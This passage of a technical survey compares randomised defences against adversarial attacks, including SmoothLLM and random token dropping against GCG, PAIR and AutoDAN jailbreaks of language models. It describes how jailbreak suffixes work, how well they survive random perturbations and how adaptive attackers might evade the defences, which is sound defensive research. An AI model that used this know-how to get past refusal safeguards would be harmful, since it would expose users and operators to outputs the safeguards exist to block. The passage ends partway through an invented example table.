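$$p(1-h)-(1-p)h=p-h.$$

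At their settings of $p=0.5$ and $h=0.3$, the slope is 0.2, so the average answer rises with the true margin throughout each interval. It also jumps upwards between intervals, so averaging enough repeated queries restores the correct order everywhere. Without averaging, the random and deterministic versions performed almost identically.

They also varied the deterministic version's parameters and tested it against several forms of the Square attack. The share of bands on the rising line could vary from about 0.015 to 0.9 without a large loss of protection. Larger values of $\tau$ steadily improved protection but changed the scores more. The stable range for the share is wide, but these tests covered only one family of attacks.

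A defence without randomness can still be vulnerable. An earlier deterministic defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, also reshapes the margin to mislead the attacker. Fu and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with an attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues describe the same idea, which raised the Square attack's success on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%.

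Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, likewise argue that attackers can average random outputs away. Their deterministic defence uses the network's gradients to alter its scores so that they point the attacker in a misleading direction. They also analyse a random version that returns the true scores with probability $p$ and the altered ones otherwise. The lower bound on the attacker's wrong decisions contains the factor $(1-p)^2$, so it is largest at $p=0$, where the defence always returns the altered scores.

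Gradient confusion has a distortion budget $\xi$, which limits the total change to the class probabilities. The main comparisons use only one budget, 0.5, and one level of input noise, 0.01, so they don't show how either defence responds to its parameter. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against gradient confusion, 47.3% against random scaling and 80.5% against input noise. But gradient confusion also changed the probabilities far more than input noise did, by an average total of 0.58 compared with 0.11 on ImageNet. The 0.58 exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. One of the paper's four authors also worked on Random Logit Scaling. A fairer comparison would raise the input noise until both defences changed the probabilities or reduced clean accuracy by the same amount,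 and then attack each with the method that suits it.

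## Random changes to language-model prompts

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, the language-model counterpart of an adversarial example. In attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search finds a suffix, often a meaningless string of characters, that makes the model comply when it is added to a harmful request. Other attacks, such as PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), use a second language model to reword the request until it works. Defences that randomly change the prompt rely on the suffix being more fragile than the request. A model can usually understand a question with a few typing errors, but the same errors may stop a suffix from working.

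### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced a defence with three parameters: the share $q$ of characters to change, the number of copies $N$ and a vote threshold $\gamma$, which is normally one half. For each prompt, the defence does the following:

1. It makes $N$ copies and replaces a random share $q$ of the characters in each with random characters.
2. It runs the language model on every copy.
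3. A judge, which is a separate program, decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. If more than a share $\gamma$ of the answers are jailbreaks, the defence returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

A tie counts in the defence's favour, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both. Besides this "swap" version, Robey and colleagues tested one that inserts extra characters and one that replaces a single continuous block, which they call a patch. All three can change any part of the prompt, because the defence doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it starts. Ordinary users therefore get answers to versions of their prompts that contain added errors.

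### More changes, fewer jailbreaks and worse answers

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and about half against Llama 2 (7 billion). With two copies and 10% of characters changed, swaps cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, while patches cut them to 39.8% and 11.0%. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

With four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than changing fewer, but this was a measurement error. The judge for GCG counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a jailbreak, and models often answered badly damaged prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words. A parameter sweep with such a judge can make strong settings look less secure than they are.

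The headline results probably err in the other direction. Robey and colleagues tried five values of $q$ and six of $N$, then reported the best of the 30 combinations for each model. Because they chose it on the test data, the reported attack success rates are too low, although the error is small for GCG, which was already below 1% at many settings. In the journal version, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim "improved robustness" instead of the state of the art, which they claimed in the earlier abstract.

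At a fixed setting of $q=5\%$ and ten copies, GCG's success against Vicuna fell from 58% to 1% on a different set of requests, but PAIR's fell only from 82% to 47%. A non-random filter that rejects prompts containing very improbable text worked just as well against GCG but less well against PAIR. PAIR's rewording changes what the prompt means to the model, and a few typing errors don't undo that. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the typing errors with changes that preserve meaning. It reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than rival defences on three models.

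The cost to ordinary users shows up clearly on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations with two possible answers each. These are the percentages of correct answers with swaps:

| Model | Characters changed | 2 copies | 6 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 63.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 2 | 5% | 55.1 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 76.7 |
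| Vicuna | 2% | 65.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna | 5% | 58.8 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 77.4 |

Guessing gets 50% accuracy, so Llama 2 loses almost half of its advantage over guessing with 5% of the prompt changed and 20 copies. Using more copies recovers some accuracy, as does confining the changes to a patch, which gave Llama 2 70.3% accuracy at the same setting. A patch leaves the rest of the prompt intact, but this also makes the attacker's suffix more likely to remain unchanged.

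Robey and colleagues describe the defended scores on two other benchmarks as particularly close to the undefended ones. The undefended scores there were not far above what guessing would achieve, so they had little room to fall. On OpenBookQA, which has four possible answers, Llama 2 scored 33.8% without a defence and between 22.8% and 24.8% with swaps at 5%, no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, where guessing gets about half of the answers right, it scored 51.6% without a defence.

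The paper also describes a variant in which the vote counts as a jailbreak only if the attack succeeds on every copy. Otherwise, the variant answers the original, unchanged prompt, which restores ordinary performance. But a prompt that jailbreaks the undefended model would then usually get a harmful answer. The paper reports GCG success rates of 2% or less with this variant, so the tests probably used a different rule from the one it describes.

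### A formula for the vote

To help with the choice of $q$ and $N$, Robey and colleagues derive the chance that the defence succeeds from one assumption. They call a suffix $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and let the defence pick $r=\lfloor qm\rfloor$ positions in each copy. The chance that exactly $i$ of these positions fall in the suffix is

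$$P_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{r-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{r}.$$

(Robey and colleagues print their equivalent of $r$ where the first $s$ should be, which is a slip.) A random replacement is sometimes the same character as before. With an alphabet of $v$ characters, it differs with probability $d=1-1/v$, so the chance that one copy resists the attack is

$$\alpha=\sum_{i\ge k}P_i\,\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}d^{\,j}(1-d)^{i-j}.$$

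The second sum is the chance that at least $k$ of the $i$ replacements really change the suffix. The defence fails only if fewer than half of the copies resist, so

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

This counting argument depends on how a particular suffix behaves, unlike the similar argument for sampled pixels, which holds for any network.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. They found no sudden drop at any $k$. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and then levelled off above zero. For one combination of model and attack, they fitted the curve

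$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013,$$

where $i$ is the number of changed characters. This gives 21% after one change, 11% after three, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten. An exponential curve makes sense if each change has the same independent chance of hitting a character that the attack needs, which here would be about 31%. PAIR's success fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

They therefore relax the assumption. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. If the attack is also assumed to succeed every time fewer than $k$ change, each copy resists with probability at least

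$$\alpha_{\text{lower}}=(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge k}P_i.$$

### Working out q and N

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organisation wants at least a 95% chance of stopping a GCG-style attack on Llama 2. It accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the attack's success rate on the curve above first falls below 5% at $k=6$. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix. They choose $q=0.10$ and conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

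At $q=0.10$ the defence picks 24 positions, of which ten fall in the suffix on average. At least six do so with probability 0.978, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a lower bound of 0.929 per copy. The same calculation for other values of $q$ gives these guaranteed chances:

| $q$ | Characters picked | One copy | Vote of 2 | Vote of 10 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | none | none | none | none |
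| 0.05 | 12 | 0.358 | 0.588 | 0.267 | 0.139 |
| 0.06 | 14 | 0.540 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| 0.07 | 16 | 0.690 | 0.904 | 0.945 | 0.978 |
| 0.08 | 19 | 0.837 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.99998 | over 0.99999 |

With ten copies, $q=0.10$ comfortably meets the 95% target and 0.07 just misses it. At 0.05, an average of only five chosen positions fall in the suffix, so most copies have fewer than six changes there. Each copy's guaranteed chance of success is therefore below one half, and adding more copies to the vote generally lowers the overall guarantee. Two copies do better than one only because ties count as successes for the defence. At 0.02, the defence changes at most four characters, so it can never make six changes and the bound does not apply.

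These figures are lower bounds, not observed rates, and they are so low because the calculation counts every copy with fewer than six changes in the suffix as a jailbreak. The true chance that a copy resists the jailbreak could be well above one half, so the fall from 0.588 to 0.139 doesn't mean that extra copies make the real defence worse. In the test on Vicuna described earlier, GCG succeeded only 1% of the time against $q=5\%$ with ten copies, though that test used a larger model and a different set of prompts.

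Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a less cautious estimate, which uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than six changes. The estimate is 0.950 per copy at $q=0.10$ and 0.928 at $q=0.05$. Applying the same curve at $q=0.02$ gives about 0.82, which a vote of ten would raise above 0.99. An operator who trusts the curve would conclude that $q$ hardly matters over this range, but one who relies only on the bound needs a $q$ just above 0.07, enough to pick 17 characters.

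That difference affects ordinary users, because Robey and colleagues consider the performance loss manageable only up to $q=5\%$. Their question-answering results stop at that value, and scores on an instruction-following test fell roughly linearly as $q$ rose. Meeting the target with the cautious bound therefore causes a larger loss than the PIQA table shows.

Changing the vote threshold is another option. If the defence fails only when more than 80% of the copies are jailbroken, the guaranteed chance of success at $q=0.05$ rises to 0.92 with ten copies and 0.96 with twenty. More copies now help because each copy has a 0.358 chance of resisting the attack, and the defence needs only 20% of them to do so. If the judge reliably recognises harmful answers, this change should have little effect on ordinary users. If it only looks for refusal phrases, the defence would mistakenly refuse harmless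 questions more often.

The formula for $\alpha_{\text{lower}}$ also omits the small chance that a replacement character is the same as the original. With 100 possible characters, including this chance lowers the bounds from 0.929 to 0.927 and from 0.358 to 0.347, which doesn't change any conclusion.

### Doubts about the fitted curve

The paper also labels its curves inconsistently, which is a more serious problem. It describes a second curve, $0.165\,e^{-0.112\,i}+0.043$, as the result for patches but points to a plot of swaps. The worked example uses the first curve and calls it the result for swaps. If the second curve is the one for swaps, the success rate doesn't fall below 5% until 28 characters have changed. The defence changes only 24 at $q=0.10$, so the guarantee for the recommended setting would not hold.

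Even if the labels in the example are right, the first curve starts at only 31% with no changes, which suggests that most of the suffixes didn't work on the undefended model and that their failures count as successes for the defence. Counting only the suffixes that worked to begin with would raise the share that survives six changes from 4.4% to about 14%. The bound at $q=0.10$ then falls from 0.93 to 0.84, and the vote of ten still succeeds more than 99% of the time.

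The vote formula also treats every copy as an independent trial with the same $\varepsilon$, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from an average over many suffixes. If the 1.3% at which the curve levels off consists of suffixes that still work after almost any change, they would make up about 4% of the suffixes that work without a defence, and adding copies would not stop them. The defence would succeed at most about 96% of the time, rather than 99.998%. Measuring $\varepsilon$ separately for each suffix, with many random changes to each, would show how common such suffixes are.

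Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence. They say the curve has to be fitted again for each model and attack, and that their results may not extend beyond models with 7 billion parameters. An attacker who searched for suffixes that still work after random character changes would change the curve, so a value of $\varepsilon$ measured on ordinary suffixes gives no guarantee against that attacker.

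Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the original. SmoothLLM's character changes have no usable gradient, so they attacked a substitute that averages over changed tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), then tested the resulting suffixes on the real defence. The original attack on BaRT also relied on substitutes, and its failure turned out to be due more to the substitutes than to the defence.

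### Dropping tokens at random

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that deletes random tokens instead of changing characters. The defence first runs the model on the full prompt and stops if the model refuses. Otherwise, it makes $n$ copies of the prompt, drops a random share $p$ of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model begins its answer to each copy with a standard refusal phrase. It rejects the prompt if more than a share $t$ of the copies get a refusal, and returns the answer to the full prompt if not.

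The random changes therefore affect only whether a user gets an answer, not its quality, so the prompt can be changed more heavily. The default dropping rate is 30%, with 20 copies and a threshold of 0.2, whereas SmoothLLM already loses a lot of accuracy when 5% of characters are changed.

The main tests used 150 requests with GCG suffixes that had already jailbroken a model. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the defence cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 10.7%. The model answered 98.7% of harmless questions, down from 99.3%, a difference of one question in 150. On Guanaco, another model of the same size, attack success fell from 96.0% to 6.7%, but the model refused five more harmless questions.

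Cao and colleagues varied each parameter separately on Vicuna. A higher dropping rate stopped more attacks but made the model reject many more harmless questions. A very low threshold also made it reject many more harmless questions, because a question with words missing can be impossible to answer. A high threshold let more attacks through. The number of copies mattered least, and 10 or 15 worked about as well as 20. Cao and colleagues didn't vary the parameters together, although a higher dropping rate probably needs a higher threshold.

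Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.35 recovered the one harmless question lost on Vicuna but raised attack success from 10.7% to 15.3%, or from 16 attacks to 23. The test included too few harmless questions for an operator to judge whether that trade is worthwhile. The default threshold is also slightly unclear. The algorithm rejects a prompt when more than a fifth of its copies are refused, which means at least five out of 20, but the discussion of computation uses four. If each copy of a harmless question has a 10% chance of being refused, a limit of five rejects the question 4% of the time and a limit of four rejects it 13% of the time.

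The same defaults worked much less well against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts from a handwritten one. With the defence, its success rate was 42.0% against Vicuna and 16.7% against Guanaco. Settings that work well against meaningless suffixes can therefore fail to stop many attacks written in normal sentences, as PAIR's results against SmoothLLM also suggest.

Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it covers almost no attacks at these settings. Let $c$ be the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's tokens. The defence rejects an attack if it uses enough copies and the model would refuse more than a fraction $t+c$ of them with the attacker's tokens replaced by blanks. At a 30% dropping rate, $c$ is 0.7 for one attacking token and more than 0.9 for two, so with $t=0.2$ the condition cannot be met for two or more. For a 50-token request with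 a 20-token suffix, the guarantee could apply only if each copy kept at most four of the 70 tokens. With four kept, the model would have to refuse about 95% of the copies.

The evidence for protection at the default settings therefore comes from tests, and the adaptive tests were not very demanding. In one, the attacker repeated the adversarial text so that dropping would miss some of it. With five repeats, success against the defended model fell from 11% to 3%, but success against the undefended model also fell, from 100% to 31%. With or without repetition, about one in ten of the attacks that worked on the undefended model also got past the defence, so repetition did not make the defence easier or harder to evade.

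In another test, two attacks that search by trial and error ran directly against the defended model and never succeeded. The defence answers every rejected prompt with the same fixed sentence, so its responses didn't show which attempts came closest. Cao and colleagues also tried a form of EOT with GCG, dropping a new random 30% of the tokens at each step, but the search made no progress. They used one draw per step and did not try optimising over all 20 copies, which would have taken about 20 times as much computation. GCG keeps whichever candidate scores best at each step, so with one draw it may keep a candidate that scored well only because of which tokens were dropped. Averaging over more draws would reduce that problem.

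The defence adds a modest amount of computing time. On Vicuna it added only 19% to the time per attack prompt, because it stops as soon as enough copies get a refusal. Harmless prompts rarely trigger an early stop, so ordinary users would wait closer to the 44% that Cao and colleagues measured when every copy ran. All the models in these tests and in those of SmoothLLM appeared in 2023 or earlier, and newer models may react differently to damaged prompts. An operator would therefore need to measure refusals and attack success again before reusing any of these settings.

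## Choosing parameters for deployment

An operator usually has to pick a setting before anyone attacks the system. One way to do so is to prefer a parameter-stable defence, which keeps similar clean accuracy and protection over a wide, stated range of settings, even if another defence scores higher at its best setting. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The operator doesn't know which attacks will come, so can't tune for them.
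2. The inputs used for tuning differ from the ones that users will submit.
3. The model behind the defence changes over time, and the best setting may change with it.
4. Checking a new setting properly takes an attack adapted to that setting, which is expensive.

If all four hold, the operator will often not be using the best setting, and the defence's performance at other settings matters more than its peak performance.

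Researchers tend to assume this argument without stating it. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* comes closest to stating it, because it uses a single setting against every attack to show that the defence is robust. That covers the first premise but not the other three. *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks* (2022) treats stability as a merit but doesn't mention deployment. Its training uses numerical weights to balance several goals, and multiplying or dividing them all by ten changed classification accuracy by at most 6.1%. If the weights all moved together, their balance stayed the same, so this test may be easier than it sounds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises trying bad settings, but for a different purpose.

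### Whether a setting carries over

A parameter setting that works against several attacks on undefended networks may still fail against an attack on the defence itself. With one setting, a single run of pixel deflection correctly classified between 79.2% and 95.8% of altered images across six attacks and three networks, but those images had been altered to fool the undefended networks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the defence itself using BPDA with a budget of 4/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0%. They could also force a chosen wrong label on 97% of images, counting only those that received it in nine runs out of ten.

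Sometimes no setting suits every attack. Some evidence for this comes from the learning rate, which is a training parameter and not a setting of a randomised defence. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* found that raising the learning rate helped against query-based attacks, while lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. The proposed explanation is that a higher learning rate produces a smoother network, whose loss changes more gradually, so a query-based attacker needs a larger perturbation. But adversarial examples made on another network are then more likely to work, because that network is typically smooth too.

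Settings also transfer poorly between datasets, as the certified pixel-sampling and diffusion results showed. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether they transfer between models. Its defence protects vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches, when they discard unimportant patches to save computation. The attacker alters the image so that the network keeps patches it would normally discard, which slows it without necessarily changing its answer. The defence resizes the image by a random factor, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and applies JPEG compression.

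Goyal and colleagues swept all three parameters and reported three representative settings. The clean accuracies and attack success rates in the table match those of DeiT-Small, the larger of their two networks. Attack success here is the share of the computational savings that the attack undoes.

| Resizing factor | Median window | JPEG quality | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
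| 0.95–1.05 | 3 | 90 | 79.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.90–1.10 | 3 | 75 | 76.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.70–1.30 | 7 | 30 | 51.4% | 2.3% |

The middle setting still protected well when used unchanged on DeiT-Tiny, a smaller network than DeiT-Small. It reduced the attack's success rate from 56.5% to 8.9%. But it lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points on DeiT-Tiny (79.0% to 67.4%), compared with 7 points on DeiT-Small (83.5% to 76.5%). An operator willing to lose up to ten points would therefore accept the setting on DeiT-Small but not on DeiT-Tiny. The test used only 500 images, so chance could explain part of the difference. The attack also wasn't adapted to the defence.

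### Tuning automatically

If a program can find a good setting cheaply, stability matters less. Rounds, Henry and Duskin, in *Anti-Adversarial Input with Self-Ensemble Model Transformations*, tested this on images from ten ImageNet classes. They made adversarial examples with four standard attacks and kept only those that fooled the undefended network. An optimiser then searched for the ranges of each random transformation that restored the network's original label most often. The defence averaged the raw scores from 25 transformed copies. These are the results on test images, in percent:

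| Transformation | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | EfficientNet-B2, clean | EfficientNet-B2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Crop and zoom | 80.4 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 71.5 |
| JPEG | 68.5 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 63.7 |
| Blur | 56.5 | 42.8 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Crop and zoom, then JPEG | 78.3 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 73.7 |

The search worked well for cropping, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, its score counted only adversarial images, which let it choose a blur that lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 22 points. The best transformation under attack also depended on the network. Adding JPEG compression helped EfficientNet-B2 and slightly hurt ResNet-50.

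There is some evidence for the second premise here too. Cropping made ResNet-50 more accurate on clean images than it was without a defence, but EfficientNet-B2 showed no such gain. Rounds and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50 improved because the ten chosen classes happen to be easier to recognise when enlarged, and call this a possible bias from tuning on a particular set of images. For example, the chosen crops can never consist of the lower left quarter of a picture, which would be a problem for users whose subject is often there.

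These numbers measure how well a search can tune the defence's parameters against four known attacks on the undefended network. They don't show that the tuned defence is secure. An attacker who prepared for random cropping broke an earlier version of the defence almost every time.

Other researchers choose a separate setting for each input. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) computes the noise level from the diffusion model's response to the image, and treats a single shared level as a special case. This could help when inputs vary a lot. But somebody still has to set the reference noise level in the formula, and an attacker who can change the image may also be able to change the noise level computed from it.

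### What it costs to test a setting

Testing several parameter settings against a strong attack can take months. An attack on 200 images with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step runs the defence 800,000 times. If each run and its gradient take 10 milliseconds, testing one setting takes about two hours on one processor. If they take a second, as they might for a diffusion defence, one setting takes nine days and a sweep of ten takes three months.

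Researchers sometimes skip tests that need too much compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) leaves one rival defence out of its adaptive evaluation because that defence runs a diffusion model three times per input. According to the paper, the defence should behave like DiffPure. That may well be right, but an operator choosing between the two would be relying on a guess.

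Even a stable defence requires a computationally intensive sweep, because the only way to learn that it is stable is to run a strong attack at many settings. The operator can skip the sweep only if someone else has already done it, or if an earlier result still holds after the next change of model. The MOAT test suggests that protection may stay steady while clean accuracy changes.

### Objections to preferring stability

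A defence can be stable across parameter settings because it is weak at all of them. For example, the fully invariant network that Gao and colleagues describe gets no protection from its random transformation, and its results would not change with the settings. In *DRIFT* (2025), the protection from both JPEG compression and BaRT fell close to zero under adaptive attacks on all four networks tested. *DRIFT* proposes a competing defence, but its finding agrees with the results of earlier attacks on BaRT. Stability should therefore count as an advantage only if the defence also provides a minimum level of protection.

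A sharply peaked defence may still be worth using if the operator can reliably find its best setting. The invented comparison of defences A and B showed that this depends on the chance of choosing the right setting, but it also depends on how often that setting changes. Suppose a sharply peaked defence keeps 60% accuracy under attack when tuned, drops to 30% whenever the model is updated, and takes two weeks to re-tune. It averages 52.5% with an update every eight weeks and 45% with one every four weeks. A stable defence that always kept 45% would be worse on average in the first case and equal in the second. But the average is the wrong figure if attackers can wait for an update, because they can then attack while accuracy is 30%. An operator who can delay each update until re-tuning is finished avoids this problem and should probably choose the sharply peaked defence.

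A wide plateau in accuracy may also result from a weak attack. BPDA often computes gradients as if the defence returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this assumption is nearly true for blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion models change even clean images in a structured way, which makes the attack much less effective. A sweep of diffusion noise levels under BPDA could therefore show high, flat accuracy at settings that a better attack would break. Lee and Kim tested their own defence, which purifies each image eight times, and measured 88.4% accuracy under BPDA but 55.8% under their stronger attack.

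Even a well-tested plateau is evidence only about the kind of attack used in the test. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. This doesn't contradict the earlier results at 8/255, because those attacks had a per-pixel limit, but real attackers don't have to respect one.

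Those who favour stability can reply that these are faults in the tests, and that a sharp peak found with a weak attack is no more trustworthy than a plateau. That seems right. The four premises support choosing a defence that works well across settings under strong attacks, but not preferring a flat curve for its own sake.

### Repeated attempts

Random defences have a weakness that no choice of noise level fully removes. Suppose an altered image fools the defence with probability 0.05 on each independent try. An attacker who submits it 20 times succeeds at least once with probability

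$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* uses the term "Nag Factor" for an attacker's ability to resubmit an image until a randomised defence misclassifies it. The name comes from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting it gains nothing.

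The paper tested this with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping them into votes of different sizes. It compared the result with a version that reused the same noise for every prediction. The random version became less accurate as the number of tries grew, while the fixed version's accuracy did not fall. The random version did worse than the fixed one at every vote size, including the usual 100 copies.

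Larger votes protect against an attacker who relies on occasional lucky draws, but not against a good adversarial example that fools the model on many draws. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that 16 random trials per image were enough for a relatively strong defence. If each draw is wrong 5% of the time, a vote of 15 is wrong less than once in a million predictions, and 20 tries gain the attacker almost nothing. But if an attack has raised the error rate of a single draw to 40%, the vote is wrong 21% of the time, and an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once with probability 0.99.

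Repetition also gives the attacker information. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), simulated attackers submitted each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers. This raised the paper's measure of attack success by 16.7%.

### Fixed seeds, query limits and secret parameters

Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes every prediction repeatable, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same input. It may also reduce protection. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* found that, under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Most of the robustness survived, as the paper emphasises, but a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with its broader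 claim that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce robustness. The smoothing and energy-based defences it tested fit that claim better.

A leaked seed is a greater danger, as the diffusion tests with known draws showed. But Liu and colleagues found that an attacker must know every draw to remove most of the robustness. In the 67% test, only the initial noise is described as random. If the draws during denoising stayed random, that would help explain why accuracy remained so high. For randomised smoothing, a fixed and known seed also invalidates the certificate, although attackers who knew the noise did no better in the tests once each vote used at least five copies.

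An operator could compute the seed from the input, so that different images get different noise. Identical images would then get identical answers, but changing one pixel by one brightness level would produce a new draw, so an attacker could keep trying new draws.

Limiting queries reduces the number of tries an attacker gets, but the limit has to be very strict. If each try has a 0.05 chance of success, keeping the overall risk below 10% allows only two tries. A limit per account also does little against a group, since 20 accounts with one try each have the same 64% chance of at least one success as one account with 20 tries. Query limits are more useful against attackers who need thousands of queries to build an adversarial example.

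Keeping the parameters secret offers limited protection. Athalye and Carlini note that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. An attacker can also average over a range of plausible settings, much as EOT averages over random draws. Secrecy may help least when a defence is parameter-stable, because an adversarial example that works at one setting could well work at nearby settings.

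All of these measures assume that the random number generator works as intended. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomised smoothing in which an attacker influences the generator to replace the noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings, so passing those tests doesn't show that a defence draws noise from the distribution its certificate assumes.

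### Comparison with adversarial training

An adversarially trained network is deterministic, which avoids the problems of repeated attempts and secret random draws. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* describes adversarial training as the standard training-time defence, but one that requires a lot of computation. *DRIFT* found that adversarially trained networks stayed partly robust under the adaptive attacks that reduced BaRT's robustness to nearly zero, though adversarial training significantly reduced their clean accuracy.

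Adding randomness to an adversarially trained network can make it worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, randomly masked features in such a network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 56.6% under PGD and from 48.2% to 73.0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as PGD, so the 16-point gap suggests the masking was disrupting AutoAttack. An adaptive attack then cut the masked network's accuracy from 50% to 26%, while the accuracy of the network without masking hardly changed. The researchers suggest randomness raises average robustness but lowers worst-case robustness.

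Adversarial training requires extra computation before deployment, while a random defence requires it at every prediction. Training on adversarial examples made with ten PGD steps takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. For 50,000 images and 100 passes through the data, the extra computation is equivalent to about 150 million predictions. A random defence that averages 20 draws adds 19 runs of the network to each prediction, so its extra computation exceeds that of adversarial training after about eight million predictions. Repeating adversarial training after every model update would raise this threshold.

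Adversarial training also needs tuning, as the irregular results of Duesterwald and colleagues suggested. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 hours of GPU time. Choosing separate settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training reduced error by up to 80% on clean inputs and 43% on adversarial ones. A deterministic defence therefore still requires choosing parameters, but most of that work happens before deployment, and the result is easier to test.

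Randomness can also be confined to training. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a graphics processor at reduced voltage, which causes small random errors in its arithmetic, then ran the trained networks at normal voltage. These networks were more robust to PGD than those trained at normal voltage, with or without adversarial training, although the gain was smaller for the deepest network. Power use during training fell by 34–39%. The researchers chose the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished, so these preliminary results don't show how robustness depends on the voltage.

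### A selection procedure

An operator who still wants a random defence can choose its setting as follows:

1. Fix a floor for clean accuracy, a minimum level of protection, and the number of tries an attacker gets.
2. State the plausible range of settings, including zero strength, and the changes in inputs and models that the system is likely to face.
3. Attack every setting with methods adapted to it, and keep the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves.
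4. Discard the settings that miss a floor, then choose among the rest by worst case or by regret.
5. Confirm the choice on fresh data with the strongest attack available.
6. Repeat the test after each change of model.

The choice between worst case and regret in the fourth step can matter a lot. In this invented example, the clean-accuracy floor is 80%, the protection floor is 20%, and the last three columns give accuracy under the most damaging attack:

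| Setting | Clean accuracy | Current system | Unusual inputs | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88% | 30% | 28% | 29% |
| Medium | 86% | 45% | 26% | 40% |
| High | 84% | 41% | 24% | 43% |
| Very high | 76% | 48% | 35% | 46% |

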